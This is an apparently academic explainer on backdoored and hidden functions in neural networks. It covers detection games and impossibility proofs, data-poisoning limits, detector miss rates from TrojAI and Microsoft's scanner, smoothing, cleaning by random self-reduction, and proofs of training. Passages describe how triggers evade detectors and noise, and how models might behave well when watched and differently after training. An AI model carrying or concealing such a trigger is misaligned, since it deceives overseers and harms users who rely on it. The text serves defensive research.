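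Christiano and colleagues study a game in which a defender checks each input as it arrives. The game concerns a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all networks with a given architecture.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
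4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description and run it on random inputs. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

The game would be hopeless for the defender if the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger x*. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single 40-bit input and 0 on all others. The attacker could choose f to output 1 at x* and f* to output 1 at some other random input. Either way, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at a random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess. An attacker who could pick the trigger could do the same by picking x* before f. Under the actual rules,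 f almost certainly outputs 0 at x*, so f* has to output 1 there, and the defender wins by flagging any input on which the function outputs 1.

How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, it contains a function that gives those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. The class above has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single input, because one of its functions outputs 1 there and another outputs 0, but it can't shatter two inputs, because none of its functions outputs 1 on both. For neural networks, ARC puts the VC dimension at roughly the number of parameters.

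Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension d, the best possible confidence is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(dε) )

where Θ hides a constant factor. Their proof gives a method with confidence of at least 1 − 15dε, and shows that none can do better than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, unless guessing does. In the 40-bit example, f and f* differ on two inputs, so ε is 2⁻³⁹ and the defender fails less than three times in 100 billion. For a network with d equal to a billion, the method is guaranteed to beat guessing only if the two functions differ on fewer than one input in 30 billion.

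The defender trains replacements for the suspect function, each on random inputs labelled by that function. Each replacement then predicts the function's output on the input being checked. If most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output, the defender flags the input.

This works if the training sample is small enough to miss the inputs on which f and f* differ, because a replacement trained on f* is then also a replacement for f. The sample must still be large enough for the replacement to predict well. A known learning algorithm errs with probability at most d/m after m − 1 examples. If m is about 1/(5ε), a sample has at most a one in five chance of including an input on which f and f* differ, and a vote among replacements trained on different samples corrects for the samples that do. The remaining chance of failure is about 3d/m. For d = 10 and ε of one in a million,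 each replacement needs about 200,000 examples, and the defender wins about 99.985% of the time.

An attacker who uses a shattered set limits all detection methods. If D is concentrated on such a set, changing the function's output at x* produces another function in the class that is no more unusual than the original.

### Defenders with limited time

That learning algorithm takes exponential time, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle. A class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any of its functions from random labelled examples, with high probability and small error. Such an algorithm can train the voters, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, as long as ε is below a limit that shrinks only polynomially. Some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, at least in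 a model of computation where all programs can query the same random function.

Efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size logic circuits, which can express essentially anything a neural network can, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, the original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The backdoored function contains a "punctured" key, which gives the right output for every input except x*, and a stored wrong output for x*.

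Christiano and colleagues show that nobody can efficiently tell the original function from the backdoored one by considering a third circuit, which has the punctured key and the correct stored output. This circuit agrees with the original on every input, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored function in one stored bit. To notice that the bit is wrong, a defender would have to predict the correct bit from the punctured key, which the key's security rules out. So even a defender who is given the trigger does only negligibly better than guessing.

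Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and outputs a value when it reaches a leaf. If the path to a leaf tests k different bits, a uniformly random input reaches that leaf with probability 2⁻ᵏ. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, its trigger must therefore follow a long path in f*, unless the trigger's path in f was already long, which is unlikely for a random trigger.

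For a tree with at most s leaves, the defender flags an input if its leaf has probability δ/s or less. This raises a false alarm on at most a fraction δ of inputs, because there are at most s leaves. It misses at most a fraction δ of triggers if ε is below δ²/s². With 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, the defender flags any input that takes 17 or more questions. The 40-bit key, written as a tree, takes 40 questions. The check takes no more computation than running the tree once.

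Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic, because it looks at how the function computed its answer instead of comparing the answer with a prediction. The obvious extension to other circuits would be to flag any input that causes an unusual pattern at some gate, but a counterexample found by Thomas Read defeats it. With four bits, and with multiplication standing for "and", the two functions are

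f = x₄x₃

f* = ((x₁ or x₄x₂)x₂ or x₄x₃)x₃

The two functions differ only on the input 1110. In the n-bit version they also differ on a single input, but every gate in f* receives every pattern of inputs at least one time in eight. Since no pattern is rare at any gate, a defender would have to simplify the formula before looking for rare patterns.

### Backdoors planted through labels

Many attackers can only slip examples into the training data and can't choose the function itself. Kaneko proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of those examples cannot plant a trigger condition that is cryptographically hard to recover.

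Let V be the trigger condition, which is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, and let S be a set of random inputs labelled according to V. Training on S produces a model. Define h(x) as 1 if that model misbehaves on x, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the backdoor fails on a fraction ε₁ of triggers and acts by mistake on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Then

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] = ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

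Since h approximates V well and V influenced the training only through the labels in S, the attacker's procedure is a way of learning V from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure. If V is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it affects the model only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy condition, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard condition, the model had to multiply all 16 numbers by secret weights, add the products modulo 1,024, and compare the result with 512. The attacker and the defender each trained a model on equally large samples.

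| Trigger condition | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

These results are for 10,000 triggers in the training data, and guessing scores 50%. Under the hard condition, the attackers' models still scored 82–87% on the examples they had trained on, so they had memorised the triggers without learning the rule. In three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, defenders also recovered the condition about as accurately as attackers planted it.

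The main limit is that the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and Kaneko's proof gives no way to find the first one. In another experiment, a trigger was any text that contained all of k chosen strings, and the defender used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers. For k up to 2, this worked as well as having the true labels. For k = 10, most runs failed to recover the condition within 10,000 examples. The theorem also does not cover attackers who optimise the training inputs themselves. It concerns recovering the trigger condition, not deciding whether a model has one.

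### Detection as a hypothesis test

That decision is the subject of Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In their setting, an attacker may replace a fraction γ of N training examples with examples from another distribution, and a detector has to decide whether this happened. A universal detector must have an error rate of at most α for every pair of clean and backdoor distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. If there are |X| possible examples, it needs

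N ≥ ½ log 2α + √( ¼(log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/(2α)) )

When there are infinitely many possible examples, no universal detector beats guessing. This holds even for a detector that sees the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly, so one that sees only the trained model can't beat guessing either.

The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Suppose all clean examples are equally likely, and the attacker draws from a secret random subset containing 0.1% of them. Each poisoned example looks ordinary by itself. The only clue is that examples repeat too often, and the first repeats appear after roughly √(β|X|) draws.

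For α = 10% and β = 0.1%, the bound is about 10¹¹⁶ examples for black-and-white images of handwritten digits and a billion for Adult, a standard table of census records. For the Iris data set, a small table of flower measurements, it is only about 60.

The theorem applies only when the detector has to handle every attack, including one designed to fool it. Pichler and colleagues stress that a detector built for a particular kind of backdoor can still succeed. The theorem also requires clean and poisoned examples to overlap a little. If β is 0, a detector that knows the clean distribution can recognise any poisoned example. Pichler and colleagues also prove that universal detection is possible when there are few enough possible examples. With ten possible examples and a tenth of the data poisoned, their formula guarantees an error below 10% once there are about 27,000 training examples.

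### How many planted triggers detectors miss

The largest test of detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Over a series of rounds, research teams submitted detectors and the organisers ran them on secret collections of clean and backdoored models (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*). The most successful approach was trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that forces a particular output.

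The programme's main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. From 2020 to early 2023, a Purdue University team's trigger inversion methods scored between 0.90 and 0.96 on image and language tasks. In a 2024 round on large language models, two teams scored 1.00. Scores were lower elsewhere, such as 0.71 for models that classify network traffic.

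A detector's false-negative rate depends on how many false alarms the user accepts, so the AUC alone does not determine it. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 misses about 37% of backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 63% at 1%.

Trigger inversion assumes a small trigger that is the same every time, so the perfect scores also don't show that large language models are safe from hidden triggers. Reese and colleagues call these models an unsolved security problem because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

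*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. Models tend to memorise poisoned training examples, so the scanner prompts a model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, under 510 different settings. The model often outputs some of these poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur and tests each one for signs of a trigger, such as more predictable output and attention that processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

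The planted triggers were also much easier to find than the 40-bit key, which must be matched exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A scanner can therefore detect such a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the scanner's results. The table lists them beside those of *TokenScanner* (2026), which examines small add-ons for image generators by scoring every token in the vocabulary as a possible trigger.

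| Detector and target | Backdoored models missed | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft scanner, language models with one fixed harmful output | 5 of 41 (12%) | 0 of 13 |
| TokenScanner, seven types of attack | 3.5% | 11% |
| TokenScanner, hardest type of attack | 20% | 11% |

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector with a 20% false-alarm rate would still produce no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time. Many studies lack even this much evidence. Pichler and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers had tested almost all defences only on backdoored models.

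Suppose one add-on in 1,000 has a backdoor. At TokenScanner's error rates, a scan of 100,000 add-ons would flag about 97 of the 100 backdoored ones and 10,900 clean ones, so less than 1% of its alarms would be correct. An add-on that passed would have about a one in 26,000 chance of having a backdoor. That reduction in risk is useful for a website that hosts add-ons, but the estimate assumes that attackers don't adapt to the scanner.

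Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the trigger, and even that one would not have activated the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the harmful behaviour, tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal activations. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

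Checking inputs as they arrive looks more promising. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that detect from a model's activations that it is about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, even when their training examples didn't include the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated prompts with a known trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so switching one off might not stop the backdoor. These tests all used backdoors that researchers had planted.

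### Hidden functions without an attacker

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited time can detect a hidden function by voting if its trigger is random and rare compared with 1/d. ARC argues that deceptive behaviour that arose by itself would have to be this rare to survive, because training would correct a model that misbehaved often. But its trigger might not be random. If a model misbehaves whenever it finds signs that training is over, the trigger depends on the model's own reasoning. Replacement models might learn to reason in the same way, and they would then agree with the original, so the vote would not detect the trigger.

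The impossibility result for circuits applies only loosely to trained networks. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated function with a punctured key, but ARC points out that trained networks are already hard to understand. In the proof, a defender who had the original key could easily spot the trigger. A developer's records of the training process might serve a similar purpose. Mechanistic defences may transfer best because they look for the computation that recognises the trigger, however it got there. So far, the main example of a mechanistic defence that provably works is for decision trees.

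Kaneko's result helps when a hidden function causes misbehaviour often enough for people to collect examples, as with the prompts that made Haiku 4.5 reject correct sums. Developers can label those prompts and train a model to recognise others like them. Rerunning the original training would not be enough, because even if it produced a second model with the same hidden function, someone would still have to recognise the misbehaviour.

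The hypothesis test of Pichler and colleagues doesn't apply because it is about whether someone tampered with the training data. For a model that developed a trigger from clean data, the correct answer to that question is "no".

The practical detectors transfer unevenly to unplanned hidden functions. Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised poisoned examples, which a model with an unplanned hidden function may not contain. Trigger inversion searches the finished model, so it can also find natural triggers, and Reese and colleagues say that some of the TrojAI programme's methods can help find and fix such flaws. TrojAI's organisers tried to make deceptive behaviour emerge by itself by training agents in simple simulated worlds where the rewards favoured behaving well under observation and differently afterwards. No agent learned to do this without help, though the organisers could easily plant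 the behaviour by poisoning the training data. The programme therefore produced no natural example of deceptive behaviour on which to test detectors.

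## Removing hidden functions without finding them

A defender can sometimes remove a hidden function without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The theorems about undetectable backdoors don't rule out removing them, because a cleaning procedure can treat every network the same way, without knowing which ones are backdoored. It only has to get useful answers out of the network without letting the attacker's choices affect them. Further training alone is unreliable, since a backdoor's signature check can survive it.

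### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Let f be the original classifier, and let ε be a list of random numbers, one for each input value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which Pr[f(x + ε) = c] is largest

A small trigger gets lost in the noise, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove how small it has to be. If the most common class has probability p, and p is above ½, then g gives the same answer for every input whose distance from x is less than

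R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A share p of a bell curve lies below Φ⁻¹(p), measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and f answers "stop sign" for 97.7% of the noisy copies of a photograph. Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2, so R is about 1. An attacker could then change 100 pixel values by 25/255 each without changing the smoothed answer.

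The proof considers all classifiers that give the top class with probability p around x. The worst of these for the defender has a flat boundary at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. If x moves by less than that distance, more than half of the noisy copies stay on the same side of the boundary. The theorem holds for any f, including a network that an attacker designed.

Smoothing defeats the simplest form of the signature backdoor. Changing 513 colour values by one step each moves a photograph by √513/255, or about 0.09. If the smoothed classifier has a radius of 1 at that photograph, adding a signature can't change the classifier's answer.

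This method requires extra computation and reduces accuracy. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the defender has to estimate it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) gives the usual settings as 100,000 noisy copies per input and a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, this procedure can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ. A larger radius therefore needs more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate. The table gives the results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

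| Noise σ | Accuracy after smoothing | Radius | Images classified correctly with at least that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

For networks that output a number between −1 and 1, the defender can average the outputs instead of taking a vote. Goldwasser and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on planting backdoors, prove that this limits how much a small change to any input can affect the result, even if the network is malicious. With bell-curve noise, moving the input by a distance t changes the average by at most 2(2Φ(t/2σ) − 1), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. For the signature trigger and σ = 0.5, this limit is about 0.14, compared with a change of 2 without smoothing. The averaged network stays accurate only if the true answers also change gradually as the input changes.

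### Triggers that survive the noise

The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can change the input by more than the radius. A patch that turns nine pixels of a greyscale image from black to white changes the image by √9 = 3, which is more than most of the radii above. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that an attacker can store the signature with an error-correcting code, so that it remains readable after the noise is added. The trigger then has to change the input by much more than σ, which may or may not be noticeable.

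The 40-bit component shows both outcomes. Suppose the defender flips each input bit with a probability of 10% and takes the most common output over many tries. When the input is the key, only 1.5% of the noisy copies still match it, so the smoothed output is x₁, the correct value. But if the attacker had made the component misbehave on every input within eight bits of the key, about 98% of the noisy copies would still be triggers, and the hidden function would survive.

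Widening the trigger makes it easier to find by testing. With a 40-bit key, about one input in 11,000 is within eight bits of the key, so a million random tests would almost certainly find one. Longer inputs remove this drawback. With a 400-bit key and a margin of 80 bits, the trigger easily survives the same noise, yet fewer than one input in 10³³ activates it.

A certificate for a widened trigger would be valid but useless, because it guarantees only that the answer is stable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker interested in one particular input can corrupt the network's answers on everything near it. The network then gives the attacker's answer for the noisy copies too, and its overall accuracy barely changes.

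### A calculator that is sometimes wrong

The alternative is to run the network on inputs far from the one in question. In the MIT lecture *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa (2026) explains the idea with a faulty calculator. Suppose you need 595 + 1431, but the calculator might be wrong about that sum. You can pick a random number r, have the calculator work out (595 + r) + (1431 − r), repeat this with other values of r, and take the most common answer.

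This is a random self-reduction, which computes the answer to one particular question from the answers to random questions of the same kind. Each attempt uses three calculations, so if the calculator is wrong on a random 15% of calculations, an attempt is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the attempt makes a wrong final answer very unlikely.

A malicious manufacturer could still defeat this version by making the calculator give a wrong answer whenever 595 is one of the numbers. Each question has to be completely random on its own to protect against an attacker.

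Polynomials allow this. Let f be a polynomial of degree d in n variables, using whole numbers that wrap around after some large prime. A suspect model M agrees with f on all but a fraction 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, but an attacker chose where it is wrong. To find f(x\*) for a particular input x\*, the defender does the following:

1. Draw a random direction b, which defines the line ℓ(t) = x\* + tb.
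2. Run M at the d + 1 points ℓ(1), ℓ(2), …, ℓ(d + 1).
3. Find the polynomial in t, of degree at most d, that passes through those values.
4. Evaluate that polynomial at t = 0, where the line passes through x\*.

Each point is uniformly random, so M is wrong there with probability at most 1/(3(d + 1)). The probability that it is wrong on at least one of the d + 1 points is therefore at most ⅓. If it is right on all of them, the result is exactly f(x\*), because a polynomial restricted to a line is a polynomial in t of the same degree or less. The majority answer from 100 random lines is wrong less than 0.5% of the time.

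For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with numbers that wrap around to 0 after 12. The correct answer at (3, 4) is 12, but an attacker has made M output 0 there. With b = (1, 2), the defender runs M at (4, 6), (5, 8) and (6, 10), and gets 11, 1 and 8. For degree 2, the value at t = 0 is three times the first answer, minus three times the second, plus the third. This gives 33 − 3 + 8 = 38, which wraps around to 12. The defender never runs M at (3, 4), so the false answer there has no effect.

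### An output that doesn't depend on the attacker

A cleaning procedure needs a definition of success that doesn't refer to finding a backdoor. In Vafa's version, a procedure A is secure if there is a simulator, Sim, that can draw examples from the true data but has no access to the suspect model M. For every sufficiently accurate M and every input x, A's output on x must have almost the same probability distribution as Sim's. The output must also be accurate, and A must use far fewer resources than training a new model.

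The simulator is needed only for the proof, so nobody has to run it. It is fixed before the attacker chooses M, so an output it could have produced contains almost nothing the attacker chose. The defender can check that M is accurate by testing it on random examples. The remaining assumption is that the task's correct answers have a known form, such as a polynomial.

This gives a stronger guarantee than the detection game of Christiano and colleagues in one respect, because the attacker can choose the input, whereas in their game the trigger is random. But it assumes that the attacker has no control over the task or the data distribution.

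The defender's advantage is that the random numbers are drawn after the attacker has committed to a model and an input. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves a related result about adversarial inputs. Under cryptographic assumptions, some generative tasks have a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input and is stronger than any fixed model produced with the same training budget.

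### Which roles can be cleaned

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues construct secure procedures for three kinds of function. In each case, the inputs must be distributed uniformly over a known set, such as all n-bit strings or a bounded convex region.

| Form of the correct answers | Accuracy that the suspect model needs | Cost of cleaning | Cost of learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function of n real inputs | Within δ/20n on most inputs, to give answers within δ | Number of runs doesn't depend on n, no labelled examples | At least on the order of n labelled examples |
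| Polynomial of degree d in n real inputs | Error smaller than δ by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ, on most inputs | Runs proportional to d, no labelled examples | Labelled examples grow as a power of n that rises with d |
| Decision tree on n bits that asks at most log₂ n questions | Wrong on at most about 1/(36n²) of inputs | Polynomial time, some labelled examples | Thought to take more than polynomial time |

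The suspect model must already be very accurate. For a linear function of 1,000 inputs, it has to be within 0.0005 of the truth on most inputs to guarantee final answers within 10. This is because nearly all random points in a high-dimensional space are far from x\*, and extending a line back from distant points magnifies their errors. The attacker can still choose the answer within the final margin. A refined method reduces the magnification and removes any consistent bias, but it needs labelled examples with harmless noise.

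The procedure for decision trees produces a new model instead of one answer at a time. It treats the function as a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether an odd number of bits in some subset are 1. The defender runs the suspect model to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights from clean data. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so the attacker can't influence the result. The method works for any function in which every parity that matters has a large enough weight.

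Neural networks in general have no such structure. For example, nobody knows how to use a network's answers about random, unrelated photographs to work out whether a given photograph shows a stop sign. For completely arbitrary functions, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that running a suspect model is essentially no more useful than collecting labelled examples, because the answer for one input reveals nothing about any other. Cleaning the model then takes as much work as starting again. Vafa lists as open questions what structure cleaning requires and whether natural language is random self-reducible in any meaningful sense.

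A single component may have a suitable role even if the whole network doesn't. The 40-bit component is an example, because its role, x₁, is a parity of one bit. The defender draws a random string u, flips the bits of the input x wherever u has a 1, and runs the component on both u and the flipped string. If the two outputs differ, x₁ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Each string is uniformly random by itself, so the chance that either is the key is at most 2⁻³⁹, even when x is the key. But a defender who already knows that the role is x₁ could read that bit from the input instead of running the component.

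### Putting a program in the component's place

If the role g is an explicit program, the defender can delete the component and run g instead. The remainder is then zero on every input, including triggers that nobody has found. Even if g matches the original component on a million texts, the component could still behave differently on a trigger. Replacing the component removes that behaviour, so the tests only have to show how much useful behaviour is lost.

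In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried this with attention heads. They gave a language model examples of where each head attends and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the attention from the text alone. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150 in total. The researchers then replaced original attention patterns in three of the models with the best-matching programs.

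Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A 16% rise means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 14% lower than before. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did not significantly reduce accuracy.

Part of this success comes from heads that do little. In TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), setting the easiest quarter of the heads to zero did no more damage than replacing them with programs. Hayes and colleagues think that many of these heads mostly attend to the first token and contribute almost nothing. If replacing such a head does little damage, that is weak evidence that the program describes the head's role correctly, but a good reason to delete the head. In GPT-2 and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, replacing heads with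 programs worked better than deleting them at every level tested.

The experiment replaced only the attention patterns. It kept all the neurons and the weights that determine what a head copies from each position, so a hidden function could remain in those parts. The programs can also introduce new components that need checking, because they had access to spaCy, a language-processing library whose parsers are themselves trained neural networks.

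Complete replacement is so far realistic only for small networks, such as the modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues. For larger models, a compromise is to keep the component and limit how far it can depart from its role:

output = g(x) + r(x), with r(x) cut off at −δ and δ

If the key of the 40-bit component begins with a 1, the component outputs 2 on that key. With δ = 0.01, the limited version outputs 1.01 instead. The limit ensures the bounded guarantee, that the output stays within δ of g's. It doesn't change the output on ordinary inputs if their remainders are already within δ. The defender still has to run g alongside the component, and small remainders from many components can add up.

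### Controlling how the network is trained

A customer can also try to prevent tampering. If the customer specifies the training program, the data and the random numbers, training has only one correct result, so the supplier has no freedom to plant anything. The random numbers have to be specified because the striped backdoor changes only those.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to control the random numbers. The customer can supply them, the supplier can prove that they were drawn correctly, or several servers can generate them together. In a simple version of the last method, each server commits to a secret number, and then all of them reveal their numbers. The total, wrapped around to a fixed range, becomes the starting point for a random number generator. If at least one server chose its number honestly and every server reveals, the total is random. The commitments prevent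 the last server from choosing its number after seeing the others.

Supplied randomness also helps with planted collisions, because the supplier no longer knows a key that produces them.

The customer then has to check that the supplier followed the instructions. Repeating the whole training run would show this if both runs rounded every number in the same way, but it would take as much computation as the original. A cryptographic proof of training can be checked much faster. The supplier first commits to the data and the weights, which makes it infeasible to change them later. The proof shows that running the agreed program on that data produces those weights. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the data or the weights.

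Producing such proofs is slow. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that, for a small digit classifier, a system called VeriML took 16.7 seconds to prove a training computation that took 1.5 seconds to run. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), another system, zkDL, can prove one forward and backward pass through a network with 10 million parameters in tens of seconds.

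Proving time adds up over a whole training run. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. They also cite about 100 hours to prove that a model was trained on CIFAR-10 with a method that protects private data. They consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every step of training a large language model.

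Proofs of fine-tuning are closer to practical because fine-tuning can leave most weights unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves updates to a small set of added weights in about 17 seconds per step, or roughly two days for 10,000 steps. Checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second. But this proof covers only the fine-tuning, so a backdoor in the original model would remain.

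Liang and colleagues have the supplier prove a test result, which takes less computation than proving the training. The supplier commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the supplier proves what score the committed model gets on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds. Committing to the weights first prevents the supplier from preparing the model for the test, but the auditor's texts are still unlikely to include the trigger.

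### What a proof of training leaves open

A proof of training rules out changes to the weights made outside the agreed procedure, but it does not show that the procedure was good. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the approach suits customers who only need computing power. A customer who relies on the supplier's expertise may not know which program to specify, and the supplier's own program could plant the backdoor.

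The training data is a similar weak point. If the supplier provides it, Vafa warns, standard cryptography can't prevent data poisoning, because honest training on poisoned examples produces a valid proof and a backdoored model. Records of the data do allow a later investigation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the supplier commits to the training data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can then request the result of any calculation on the data and weights. For example, an auditor who suspects that the phrase "Quartz ledger:" is a trigger could ask how many training examples contain it, without seeing the rest of the data. The auditor has to know what to ask about, so this is more useful for tracing a trigger than for finding one.

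Even with clean data and an honest supplier, training can produce hidden functions that nobody planned. A proof of training establishes where the weights came from, so it can't rule out a hidden function that arose from ordinary training. For example, a film-review classifier could have a valid proof of training and still change its verdict when a review contains the word "tomatoes".
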